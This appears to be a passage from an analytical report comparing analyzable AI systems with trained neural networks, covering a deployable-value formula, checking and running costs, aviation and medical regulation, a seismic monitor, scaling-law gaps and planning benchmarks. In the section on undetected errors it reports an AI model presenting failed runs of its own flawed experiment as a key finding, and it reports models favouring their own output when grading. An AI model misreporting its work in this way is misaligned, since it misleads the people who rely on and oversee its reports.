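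Another option is to translate requests into formal queries. A network turns "Can I get to Leeds before nine without changing?" into a database query, ordinary software runs it, and a fixed template presents the answer. The answer is provably right for that query and that database, and because the network doesn't write it, the network can't use its wording to flatter or mislead. But the query isn't guaranteed to match the question, since the network might have taken "nine" to mean nine in the evening. To catch such mistakes, the software can use fixed rules to turn the query back into plain English and ask the user to confirm it. If the network mistranslates 5% of requests and users notice four in five of the mistakes, 1% of the answers will be to the wrong question. The risk of mistranslation is higher for harder requests, as GPT-5.5's many wrong specifications on VeriContest suggest, and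 some requests, such as a request for comfort, can't be expressed as a query at all.

The strongest assurance comes from restricting the whole dialogue to one domain. A ticket-booking system might track five items (origin, destination, date, ticket type and payment), each of which is missing, given or confirmed. A program can check all 3⁵, or 243, possible states and prove that the system never charges a card before the passenger has confirmed the other four items. People write every reply in advance. If a trained network interprets the passenger's messages, the proof still covers what the system does with them, but not whether the network interpreted them correctly. The system also has no reply for a passenger who wants to talk about a funeral. ELIZA, by contrast, can accept any topic because its replies don't commit it to any claim or action.

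Anyone measuring such a system should replay real conversations and count how many stay inside the domain to the end. In the earlier example, counting single messages would give 90% instead of 43%.

### Whether any analyzable system can hold an open conversation

The nearest candidate is Clarity, a chat service that Guide Labs opened as an invitation-only preview in June 2026. It runs on a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions. Users can ask about anything and see, for each part of a reply, which concepts contributed and which training passages resemble it, though Madsen and colleagues don't claim that those passages caused the reply. Plant and Guo illustrate the service with examples but give no scores for its conversation. Judging by the base model's benchmark results, a reasonable guess is that it talks about as well as a small open model from 2023 or early 2024, which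 is good enough for casual questions but far below the leading chatbots of 2026.

So an analyzable system can hold an open conversation at a modest level, if readable labels on its output are enough to make it analyzable. But if the user must know beforehand what the system will or won't say, no system that can talk usefully about any subject counts as analyzable yet.

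## Measuring what a system is worth once deployed

People usually discard some of an AI system's outputs, repair others and spend time working out which are which. The mistakes they miss can do damage. Benchmark ratios, compute-equivalent gaps and lags leave all of this out. Some supporters of analyzable AI argue that systems should be compared on the outputs people can use, and that a system with lower scores can do better on that comparison. Ammann makes a related point that when nobody can verify AI output, society fails to prevent some security incidents and never adopts some useful applications.

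### A value for each task

Deployable value is the net worth of a system's output in real use, after errors, checking, running costs and restrictions on use. For one task it is

V = pB − uH − K − R

Here p is the chance that the system does the task well enough for someone to use the result, and B is the benefit when it does. u is the chance of an error that nobody notices in time, and H is the harm such an error causes. K is the cost of checking, and R is the cost of running the system. A refusal or an output that a checker rejects brings no benefit and does no harm. If the law forbids using the system for the task, V is zero regardless of the other terms.

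In an invented example, a success is worth 1. A trained network succeeds on 95% of tasks and errs on the other 5%. A person can check every output and catch every error, at a cost of 0.6 per task. An analyzable system succeeds on 70% of tasks, makes an undetected error on 0.1% and declines the rest. Running costs are negligible.

| Harm from one undetected error | Network, unchecked | Network, fully checked | Analyzable system |
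|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 50 | −1.55 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 500 | −24.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

When an error costs 1, checking is a waste of money and the network wins by 0.90 to 0.70. When an error costs 50, nobody should use the network unchecked, and the analyzable system wins by 0.65 to 0.35. The order flips where the network's extra successes are worth exactly as much as the harm from its extra errors:

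H = (0.95 − 0.70) / (0.05 − 0.001) ≈ 5.1

The analyzable system is worth 78% as much as the best way of using the network in the first row and 186% as much in the third. The ratio of success rates is 70/95, or 0.74, in every row, so a buyer who saw only that ratio would wrongly conclude that switching always loses about a quarter of the value.

The order flips again when the harm per error reaches 350. At that point the analyzable system's errors do 0.35 of harm per task, which lowers its value from 0.70 to 0.35, the same as the checked network's. But this second flip happens only if the checker is almost perfect. If the checker misses one error in 50, the checked network lets through errors on 0.1% of tasks, the same rate as the analyzable system, so it stays 0.35 behind however much harm each error does.

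The example favors the analyzable system by assuming that refusals do no harm. If every refusal caused a delay that reduced value by 1, the system's value in the third row would fall from 0.65 to 0.35, the same as the checked network's. However, the user could pass the declined tasks to the network and check those answers. This would add about 0.10 if the declined tasks were no harder than the others, though they probably would be harder.

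### How often the output is good enough to use

Many benchmarks give credit for part of a job, but an employer usually needs all of it. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

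Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. They consider a 65% score a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs from an employee. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones. Even a system that scores much higher may finish few jobs. If a job has 20 requirements and a system has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time.

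A system's value can therefore jump once it scores high enough that people no longer have to repair its work. This happened with one of Epoch's tasks, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined benchmark index. So even trained networks with similar benchmark results can produce quite different amounts of usable work.

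Tests that count only finished jobs give much lower scores. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a top success rate of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Several stronger models have come out since. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a November 2026 test by the research firm SemiAnalysis that uses long professional assignments. The best model when the test launched completed 12% of them, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

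These results reduce the possible switching penalty. A buyer who expects to give up a 95% success rate on such jobs would often be giving up 10% or 20%. The results don't make analyzable AI any better at these jobs, though. Nobody has entered a planner or a probabilistic program in these tests, and either would presumably complete none of the jobs.

### Errors nobody notices

Some failures in Epoch's October test looked like valid results. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failed runs as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a reader who did not check the set-up would have believed it.

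Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures a simpler version of this problem. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions on many topics, which a model may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its smaller relative Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra also answers more questions correctly than any model except Fable 5.2, so a model can be among the most accurate and still often give a wrong answer when it could have declined.

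Google's models guess far less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon, against 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The firm's overall score for the test is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these published figures we can work out roughly how often each model is right and wrong, and then what its answers are worth if nobody checks them:

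| Model | Right | Wrong | Value if an error costs 0 | If it costs 1 | If it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 0.65 | 0.48 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

Each model is the best choice in one of the three columns. Opus 5.5 knows the most and suits a quiz, where a wrong guess costs nothing. Argon knows the least, but once an error costs more than about four times what a right answer is worth, it is the most valuable of the three. If an error costs 50, all of them do more harm than good without a checker. (The questions are hard, so error rates in everyday use are probably much lower.)

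Argon also shows a weakness in the invented example, which assumed that the network never declines a task. A trained network can learn to decline. Suppose the network in the example succeeded on 90% of tasks, erred on 0.5% and declined the rest. If each success adds 1 and each error subtracts 50, its average value per task without checking would be 0.65, the same as the analyzable system's. An evaluator who compares a cautious analyzable system with a network that always answers may therefore be measuring the benefit of caution rather than of analyzability.

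A network's caution cannot be guaranteed. Argon's low rate was measured on one kind of question, and nobody can prove that it carries over to others. It did not fully carry over to the next model in the same family, Carbon, whose rate is nearly three times higher.

Some benchmarks now penalize errors more heavily. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, on which a submission scores zero if it contains a material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2, the model that beat it on Epoch's tasks. The rule is stricter than partial credit, but it still gives a brief with an invented citation the same score as a blank page, even though filing that brief would be worse for the client.

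### What checking costs

Checking is often the largest term and the one with the least evidence. Hong and colleagues say that a person must still evaluate the models' output and fix each mistake, but they don't say how long this takes. In 2025, the evaluation group METR ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the tools' output. The tools were those of early 2025, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but the experiment is a good model for measuring K. METR timed the whole job, including the repairs, and did not rely on the programmers' own estimates, which were that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

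Human checkers also miss some errors, especially when errors are rare and the outputs look polished. These missed errors can make the checked network's value negative. In the invented example, a checker who misses one error in five leaves undetected errors on 1% of tasks. If each one reduces value by 50, the average loss is 0.50 per task, and the checked network's value falls from 0.35 to −0.15.

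Experts also don't always agree on what is good. Under30CEO reports that SemiAnalysis complained that human experts agreed only 71% of the time on part of GDPval, an older OpenAI test of professional work. Disagreeing about the quality of a presentation is less serious than missing a wrong figure in it, but it limits what any amount of checking can establish.

Using another trained network to check the work would cost little, but Hong found that in Epoch's November test the models preferred their own output to better human work. A network that tends to overlook the same mistakes as the one that produced the work will miss some of them, and an evaluator should measure how many before setting u to a low value.

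Formal specifications change this term most. A machine checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day, and a proof checker isn't affected by fatigue or a confident tone. Suppose the network in the example could attach a valid proof to 90% of its outputs, at a cost of 0.02 per task. Its value would be 0.88 at any error cost, provided the specification covers the errors that matter. That is better than the analyzable system at every error cost, and better than the unchecked network at error costs above 1.4. On such tasks, a hybrid system saves most of the cost of checking, which is probably the strongest economic case for analyzable AI.

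### Running costs and the price of a success

A fair way to compare running costs is to divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, each success costs $2 on average. Erol and colleagues proposed this measure for language models in 2025 and called it "cost-of-pass".

A small robotics experiment illustrates how far this can depart from a score. The company Robocurve had GPT-6.2 Astra control robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright, first with the original control software and then with a modified version. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports the results, from which the last column follows:

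| Control software | Successes | AI cost per attempt | AI cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 10 | $164.34 | $328.68 |
| Modified | 10 of 10 | $12.72 | $12.72 |

With the same AI model, the success rate doubled while the cost per success fell by a factor of 26. An evaluator who tests an analyzable system with clumsy supporting software could therefore overstate its penalty by a similar factor.

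Cost per success assumes that failures do no harm and that people recognise them at once. That is reasonable when a bottle falls over on a test bench, but not when something breaks. In a separate trial with nine models in a simulated household, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven broke it at least once. The measure also doesn't work for a cheap system that is confidently wrong, because the user can't tell when to stop trying.

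Leading models are expensive to run. Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of a task in its index at $7.76 for Gemini 4 Carbon and $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) adds a figure of $12.99 for Claude Fable 5.1 and notes that Carbon costs about 13 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker open model. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) judge that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

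For professional work, though, checking the output usually costs more than the computation. Fifteen minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour is $15, about twice the $7.76 price of a Carbon task. The term R matters for analyzable AI mainly when the design is extremely inefficient. If a frontier model needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation, as today's small weight-sparse models do, the same task would cost $776 to $7,760, which would rule out almost any use. Doubling the computation would add only $7.76, which is less than the cost of checking.

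The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology has, according to research that Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief*. The cost of human checking is not falling as fast, so it will probably make up a growing share of what a trained network costs to use.

### What regulators demand

In some industries, a system has no deployable value unless it meets legal requirements. European and American regulators require that any failure that would probably destroy a large airliner be extremely improbable, which means about one in a billion per flight hour under their guidance. They also expect developers of critical flight software to trace each piece of code to a written requirement. No one can do this for a neural network's weights, because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

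The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has developed a substitute called learning assurance. Under its 2024 concept paper, an applicant must define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and give evidence that performance holds up on new data. Training must end before the system enters service. The paper covers systems that assist a person or share work with one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal guidance along these lines. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap starts with lower-risk uses and treats a network that keeps learning in service as a separate and harder problem.

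Ammann cites seL4 as an example of mathematical proof already in use. It is a small operating-system core whose code has been formally proven to meet its specification. It withstood lengthy attacks by experts on real machines, including a manned helicopter. seL4 does a different job from a trained network, so the two don't compete. But a network that advises a pilot could run on top of seL4, whose proven properties would limit what a fault in the network could affect.

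The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective, which a manufacturer can provide with test results on patients' data, without explaining the model's weights. By the end of 2024 the FDA had authorised about 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them by comparing the new device with one already on the market. Guidance from December 2024 also lets a manufacturer describe planned changes to its model and the tests for them, then make those changes without a new application.

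Analyzable AI gains much more from aviation regulation than from the FDA's regulation of medical imaging. In the most critical aviation functions, an opaque network may be worth nothing, which would make the switching penalty negative. In medical imaging, trained networks are already on sale, and an analyzable rival has to beat them on accuracy, price or the time doctors spend checking. The FDA's approach works partly because a doctor usually reads the output, so the hospital pays for that checking.

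### A seismic monitor in service

NET-VISA, a probabilistic program that monitors for nuclear tests, is a rare case of a large organisation adopting an analyzable system for a high-stakes task. Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth developed it for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization. Its written model covers where seismic events tend to occur, how long their waves take to reach each station, how likely the station is to detect them, and how often it registers noise. The program searches for the set of events that best explains all the stations' detections.

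NET-VISA's developers reported in 2013 that it missed about 60% fewer events than the automatic system then in use. It also found some events that the organisation's analysts had overlooked. In 2018 the organisation began using it alongside the older system to suggest additional events to its analysts.

Missing an event is unusually serious here compared with raising a false alarm, because a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, while a missed event could be a secret nuclear test. A program that finds more real events can therefore be worth having even if it also raises more false alarms. NET-VISA increases p and reduces the most serious errors, but it doesn't lower K much because analysts still review what it finds.

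The case is limited evidence about the switching penalty. NET-VISA replaced none of the organisation's trained networks. It outperformed an older rule-based program, and a modern network trained on the same decades of data might outperform NET-VISA. Seismology also suits this approach because physicists already know how waves travel through the Earth, while nobody has a comparable model of how a customer will read a letter. The case does refute the general claim that analyzable AI is too weak for anyone to want in practice.

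### If most uses are low-stakes

Critics can accept the formula but reply that most people use AI for tasks like drafting emails, where errors do little harm. Suppose that an error does 1 unit of harm on 90% of a company's tasks and 50 units on the other 10%. Using the numbers from the invented example, a company that uses the network for every task, and checks it only on the risky ones, gets an average value of 0.85. Using the analyzable system for every task gives 0.69. Risky tasks would have to make up about 40% of the total before the analyzable system matched the network's average value.

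So the objection succeeds against replacing the network everywhere. But it assumes that the company can tell which tasks are risky. If it can't, and uses the network unchecked for everything, the average drops to 0.66 and the analyzable system wins narrowly. An email that seems routine may contain a promise that a court will enforce. (A company that can sort its tasks would do better still with the network for the safe ones and the analyzable system for the rest.)

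Counting uses may also give the wrong weights. Kan and colleagues chose the fields for GDPx by asking where frontier AI will matter most, and their choices include chip design, cybersecurity, finance, law and biology. Mistakes are expensive in all these fields. If most of the value of AI comes from such work, low-stakes uses may make up most of the conversations but a much smaller share of the money.

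### If someone else pays for the mistakes

A buyer who doesn't bear the cost of errors has no reason to pay for fewer of them. If an error does 50 units of harm and the buyer pays for a tenth of it, the buyer's H is 5, and the two unchecked systems look about equally good to the buyer. If the buyer pays for a fiftieth, H is 1 and the opaque network looks much better, even though it causes an average net loss of 1.55 per task to everyone combined.

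This objection often correctly predicts what companies will buy, but it doesn't show that the harm doesn't exist. Evaluators should therefore calculate V twice, once with the buyer's costs to forecast adoption and once with everyone's costs to judge policy. The difference between the two results measures the costs that liability law has to shift to the buyer.

Courts sometimes make users pay for an AI system's errors. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. That is much more than the price of a chatbot subscription, though a ruined case can cost a client far more.

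### Insurance and testing instead of proof

Insurance shifts the cost of errors to an insurer but doesn't remove it. If the network makes an undetected error on 5% of tasks and each error costs 50, a fair premium is 2.5 per task, which is more than the task is worth. The analyzable system's fair premium would be 0.05. Insurance is useful to a company that could survive the average loss but not a single disaster. It may also help analyzable AI, because an insurer who can verify a low error rate can charge less. Copies of one network tend to make the same mistake at the same time, and insurers dislike risks that can all lead to claims at once.

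Testing is a much better substitute when the failure rate to be established isn't too low. After n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Establishing the analyzable system's error rate of 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without an error, which many companies could run. Establishing a rate of one failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. No testing programme can do that, so for the rarest and worst failures people need an argument about how the system works.

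Even the 3,000 trials are good evidence only while real use resembles the test, a point Dalrymple and colleagues make about self-driving cars. A proof has the same problem if its world model goes out of date, but at least its assumptions are explicit. For stable tasks where errors have moderate consequences, testing a trained network probably gives a buyer enough assurance, so an analyzable system would need other advantages to compete.

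### Which numbers are easier to bend

Deployable value depends on several estimates, which anyone with a stake in the answer can adjust. In the invented example, a supporter of switching could choose an error cost of 50 and a critic could choose 1, without either changing any test results. Large forecasts are even easier to adjust. Ammann expects mature applications of verified AI in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. That figure is a funding programme's ambition, and no buyer has confirmed it.

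Benchmark scores can be skewed too, though less easily. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private questions more weight in its index, expressly to prevent gaming. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, IBTimes UK noted that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model had taken over. Still, an outsider can rerun a benchmark and get a similar number, while two honest accountants could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the harm from a wrong legal opinion.

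A good way round this is to publish the error cost at which the two systems break even, without estimating the actual harm. In the example, that was 5.1 times the value of a success. The break-even cost depends only on success and error rates, which other people can test, and any difference in the costs of running and checking. It is also fairly stable. It would rise to 6.3 if the analyzable system's true error rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, and to 13 if the network made errors on only 2% of tasks and declined another 3%. Buyers can compare that range with the cost of an error in their own work, which is far below it for tagging holiday photos and probably far above it for a hospital pharmacy.

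## Testing whether the gap is growing or shrinking

The measures so far describe the gap at one moment. A company planning to switch in three years, or a government that might one day require the switch, also needs to know whether the gap is growing or shrinking. People who say it is growing may mean that it widens as both kinds of system get larger, or that it widens from year to year. They may also be measuring the effect of a change they made to the test or the rival system.

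The gap between an analyzable design and a trained network can grow as budgets increase and still shrink over the years, if the design's developers find improvements faster than the network's developers do.

### A score ratio that rises while the lag lengthens

In an invented example, a trained network scores 60% on a test in year 1, 76% in year 2, 86% in year 3, 92% in year 4 and 97% in year 6. An analyzable system reaches 60% in year 2, 76% in year 4 and 86% in year 6.

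| Year | Network | Analyzable system | Score ratio | Error ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 60% | 0.79 | 1.7 | 1 year |
| 4 | 92% | 76% | 0.83 | 3.0 | 2 years |
| 6 | 97% | 86% | 0.89 | 4.7 | 3 years |

The gap appears to be growing. The analyzable system's lag has tripled, and on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI's index uses, with a slope of 1, the gap grows from 0.75 units to 1.66. A supporter of switching could report that the analyzable system has gone from 79% to 89% of the network's score, but the network is close to 100% and has little room to gain, so this ratio rises even if the analyzable system improves slowly.

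If evaluators then switched to a harder test on which the analyzable system scored 50%, the same gap would put the network at 84%. The score ratio would fall from 0.89 to 0.60, although neither system had changed.

### How the gap depends on scale

Scaling laws give a precise meaning to a gap that grows with size. Suppose that a network's loss, after subtracting the floor that no training can remove, is A × C^(−b), and that the analyzable system's is A′ × C^(−b′). Setting the two equal and solving for the analyzable system's budget gives the compute-equivalent gap:

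G = (A′/A)^(1/b′) × C^(b/b′ − 1)

Here C is the network's budget. If the exponents b and b′ are equal, the last term is 1 and G is the same at every budget. If the analyzable system's exponent is smaller, G grows as a power of the budget. If it is larger, G shrinks and eventually falls below 1.

The next table starts with a G of 3 at 10²⁰ operations, uses a network exponent of 0.060, and extends the comparison to 10²⁶ operations, about the size of a frontier training run.

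| Analyzable system's exponent | Change in G for each tenfold increase in budget | G at 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | × 0.84 | 1.0 |
| 0.060 | none | 3 |
| 0.055 | × 1.23 | 11 |
| 0.050 | × 1.58 | 48 |

Such differences between exponents are easy to miss in small experiments. With exponents of 0.060 and 0.050, a tenfold increase in budget changes the ratio between the two losses by only 2.3%. The small fixed offset that Madsen and colleagues describe for their concept module would require equal exponents.

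In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) fit the ratio of two errors as a power of training compute, so the sign of the exponent shows whether the gap is widening or narrowing. They interpret the sign only if it is statistically significant when they refit the law to random resamples of the data. They trained 255 transformers, using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations each, mainly to compare performance on different kinds of text, but the method can also compare two designs.

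Some of the rankings in their results reverse as compute increases. With one set of training data, small models did worse on Singaporean English than on Nigerian English. The order switched at about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and by 10²⁰ the models performed about 2% worse on Singaporean English than on American English, and about 5% worse on Nigerian English. An evaluator who stopped at 10¹⁹ would have wrongly identified Singaporean English as the lasting problem.

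### The LSTM and the transformer

The best-documented case of a gap that grows with scale is between two opaque designs, the LSTM and the transformer. An LSTM, the older type of language network, reads text one token at a time and carries a compressed memory forward, while a transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from MIT, compares transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all trained on the same collection of web text. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, separately for each design. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best results at each budget.

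The exponent was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's budget multiplies G by about 2.4, by the formula above.

| Point of comparison | Extra computation the LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| Loss 3.4 above the floor | 7.9 times |
| Loss 2.5 above the floor | 29 times |
| Budgets of 2017 (extrapolated) | about 77 times |
| Budgets of 2023 (extrapolated, against an early type of transformer) | 352 times |

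Tests on only the smallest models would have put the penalty for keeping the LSTM at about eight, which is too low by a factor of more than 40 at 2023 budgets. Most analyzable models are at the small end of this range. For example, Kerce and Fox's divided transformers have 29 million weights, so we can't tell from their 8% higher loss how much the same restriction would hurt a frontier model's performance. Small tests can also overstate the penalty. A design that does worse than its rival at small scale might overtake it on a larger budget, but a team without that budget would already have dropped it.

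Most changes have little effect on the exponent. When the researchers undid four improvements made to transformers since 2017, the exponent moved only from 0.093 to 0.089. The LSTM's disadvantage grows with network size, but the disadvantage from other restrictions may not, so evaluators have to test each one.

The extrapolated figures are fragile. The study reconstructs a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, mostly from replacing the LSTM. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even if the fitted curve still matches the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. The numbers also changed between versions of the study. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary on an earlier version, quotes 6, 28 and 91 where the revision has 7.9, 29 and 77.

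A poor baseline could also explain part of the gap. The researchers found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. They also used a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM outperforms the transformer with the same amount of compute, because it handles earlier tokens with less arithmetic, which leaves more compute for a larger model. A penalty that grows for one version of a design may therefore not grow for its successors.

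The choice of rival can create a trend by itself. The MIT researchers consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their weights for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the researchers assume a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. Forethought doubts that assumption and cites estimates of sevenfold and twentyfold advantages that increase with scale. Similarly, an analyzable system could gain steadily on an old rival without gaining on the current one.

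Tests of this kind need little compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, so most groups that build analyzable models could run the same comparison.

### Whether readable designs would scale differently

Researchers disagree about how easily a design change can alter the exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, and that architecture and data affect only the coefficients (A and A′ in the formula). If this is right, an analyzable model that keeps the transformer should have a constant G.

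This might not hold for weight-sparse models. One of Liu and Gore's mechanisms is superposition, in which a network stores many concepts in overlapping patterns of activity. The designers of weight-sparse models try to prevent this overlap. Under Liu and Gore's theory, a model without superposition might follow a different law, though not necessarily a worse one.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that fairly modest changes to the transformer alter the scaling exponent. They worked out a separate training recipe for each variant, which few earlier comparisons had done. A model that gains layers during training matched an ordinary transformer with 1.55 times less computation at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10²¹. The fitted curves imply 2.7 times less at 10²⁵. To check the fit, they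 trained a 7.4-billion-weight model on eight times the largest budget used for fitting, and its loss matched the curve's prediction. A much smaller change, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back the output of an earlier block, also gave an advantage that grew with size.

These variants are no easier to read than other transformers. But if small changes can steepen the curve, a restriction that makes a model readable could plausibly flatten it, or steepen it if the restriction suits the problem. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) describes experiments on artificial languages built from nested parts. Convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring items in stages, improved faster with scale than transformers because their structure matched the language's.

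Researchers may also have favoured networks through their choice of which improvements to look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. Builders of analyzable AI have mostly worked with small budgets, so they have had little chance to discover designs that work well only at large scale. However, OpenAI doubts that it can ever bring weight-sparse models to the frontier partly because of how chips are wired, and a better search for algorithms wouldn't change the wiring.

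### Planning, where the analyzable method began ahead

A classical planner takes a formal description of a starting situation, a goal and the permitted actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Anyone can inspect its rules, and for years it planned far better than any language model. Valmeekam (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, described language models' progress since 2022 on a standard set of planning problems as surprisingly slow.

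*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with the classical planner Fast Downward on 600 puzzles about stacking three to five blocks. The best conventional language model solved 62.6%, and none reached 5% when the researchers disguised the same puzzles with unfamiliar words. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. However, it solved only 23.6% of a set of longer puzzles and produced a full plan for 54 of 100 puzzles that had no solution. Fast Downward solved all 600 puzzles in both forms, in an average of 0.12 seconds, compared with 40 seconds or more for o1-preview.

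In mid-2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward and found that even the best did not plan robustly. That conclusion was soon out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks of eight types, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a validation program. The results, which include models from 2026 added in a revision, are as follows:

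| System | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

All the systems attempted the same tasks, so the table shows a real change over time. Scorpion Maidu, which won part of the 2023 planning competition, solved 30 more tasks than LAMA, a planner from about 2010. GPT-5 solved 185 more than GPT-4.1, which came out four months earlier. As in weather forecasting, trained networks overtook a method that had started well ahead.

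Despite the totals, planners did better on four of the eight types of task. All three planners tested solved all 45 lift-scheduling problems, for example, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. Knowing in advance which planner suited each type would have raised the planners' total to 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. The gap in tasks solved has therefore closed or slightly reversed, but classical planners are still far more efficient. They ran on a single processor core and typically needed seconds, while the language models used orders of magnitude more energy.

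The lost lead reduces assurance only slightly if the user only wants a plan that works. The validation program catches every invalid plan, whatever produced it, so a language model with a validator counts as a hybrid system. But the validator can't guarantee that the model will find a plan when one exists, or that the plan is the shortest possible. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding shortest plans.

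A language model has since made those planners better. A planner searches faster if it has a heuristic, a rule that estimates how many actions remain before the goal. If the heuristic never overestimates, a standard search method is certain to return a shortest plan. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a heuristic for each of 13 types of task, along with a Lean proof that it never overestimates. The proof has two parts:

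1. The heuristic is zero whenever the goal is met.
2. No single action lowers the heuristic by more than one.

For the lift, the heuristic estimates the number of actions left by adding two for every waiting passenger (getting in and getting out), one for every passenger already inside, and one for each floor other than the current one where the lift must stop. A proof shows that this estimate never exceeds the true number, so a situation with an estimate of 12 is at least 12 actions from the goal. The proof covers every situation that can arise, including those in tasks far larger than any the language model practised on.

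With these heuristics, the planner solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, while Scorpion, the leading planner for finding shortest plans, solved 272. Each heuristic took about 70 minutes and $17 to develop, and the finished planner runs without a language model. Much of the lead comes from one type of task, and without it the totals are 276 and 242.

Pereira and colleagues also measured how much slower the search was with machine-checked code. When neither planner had a useful heuristic, the machine-checked search took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's but solved nearly as many tasks (162 versus 166).

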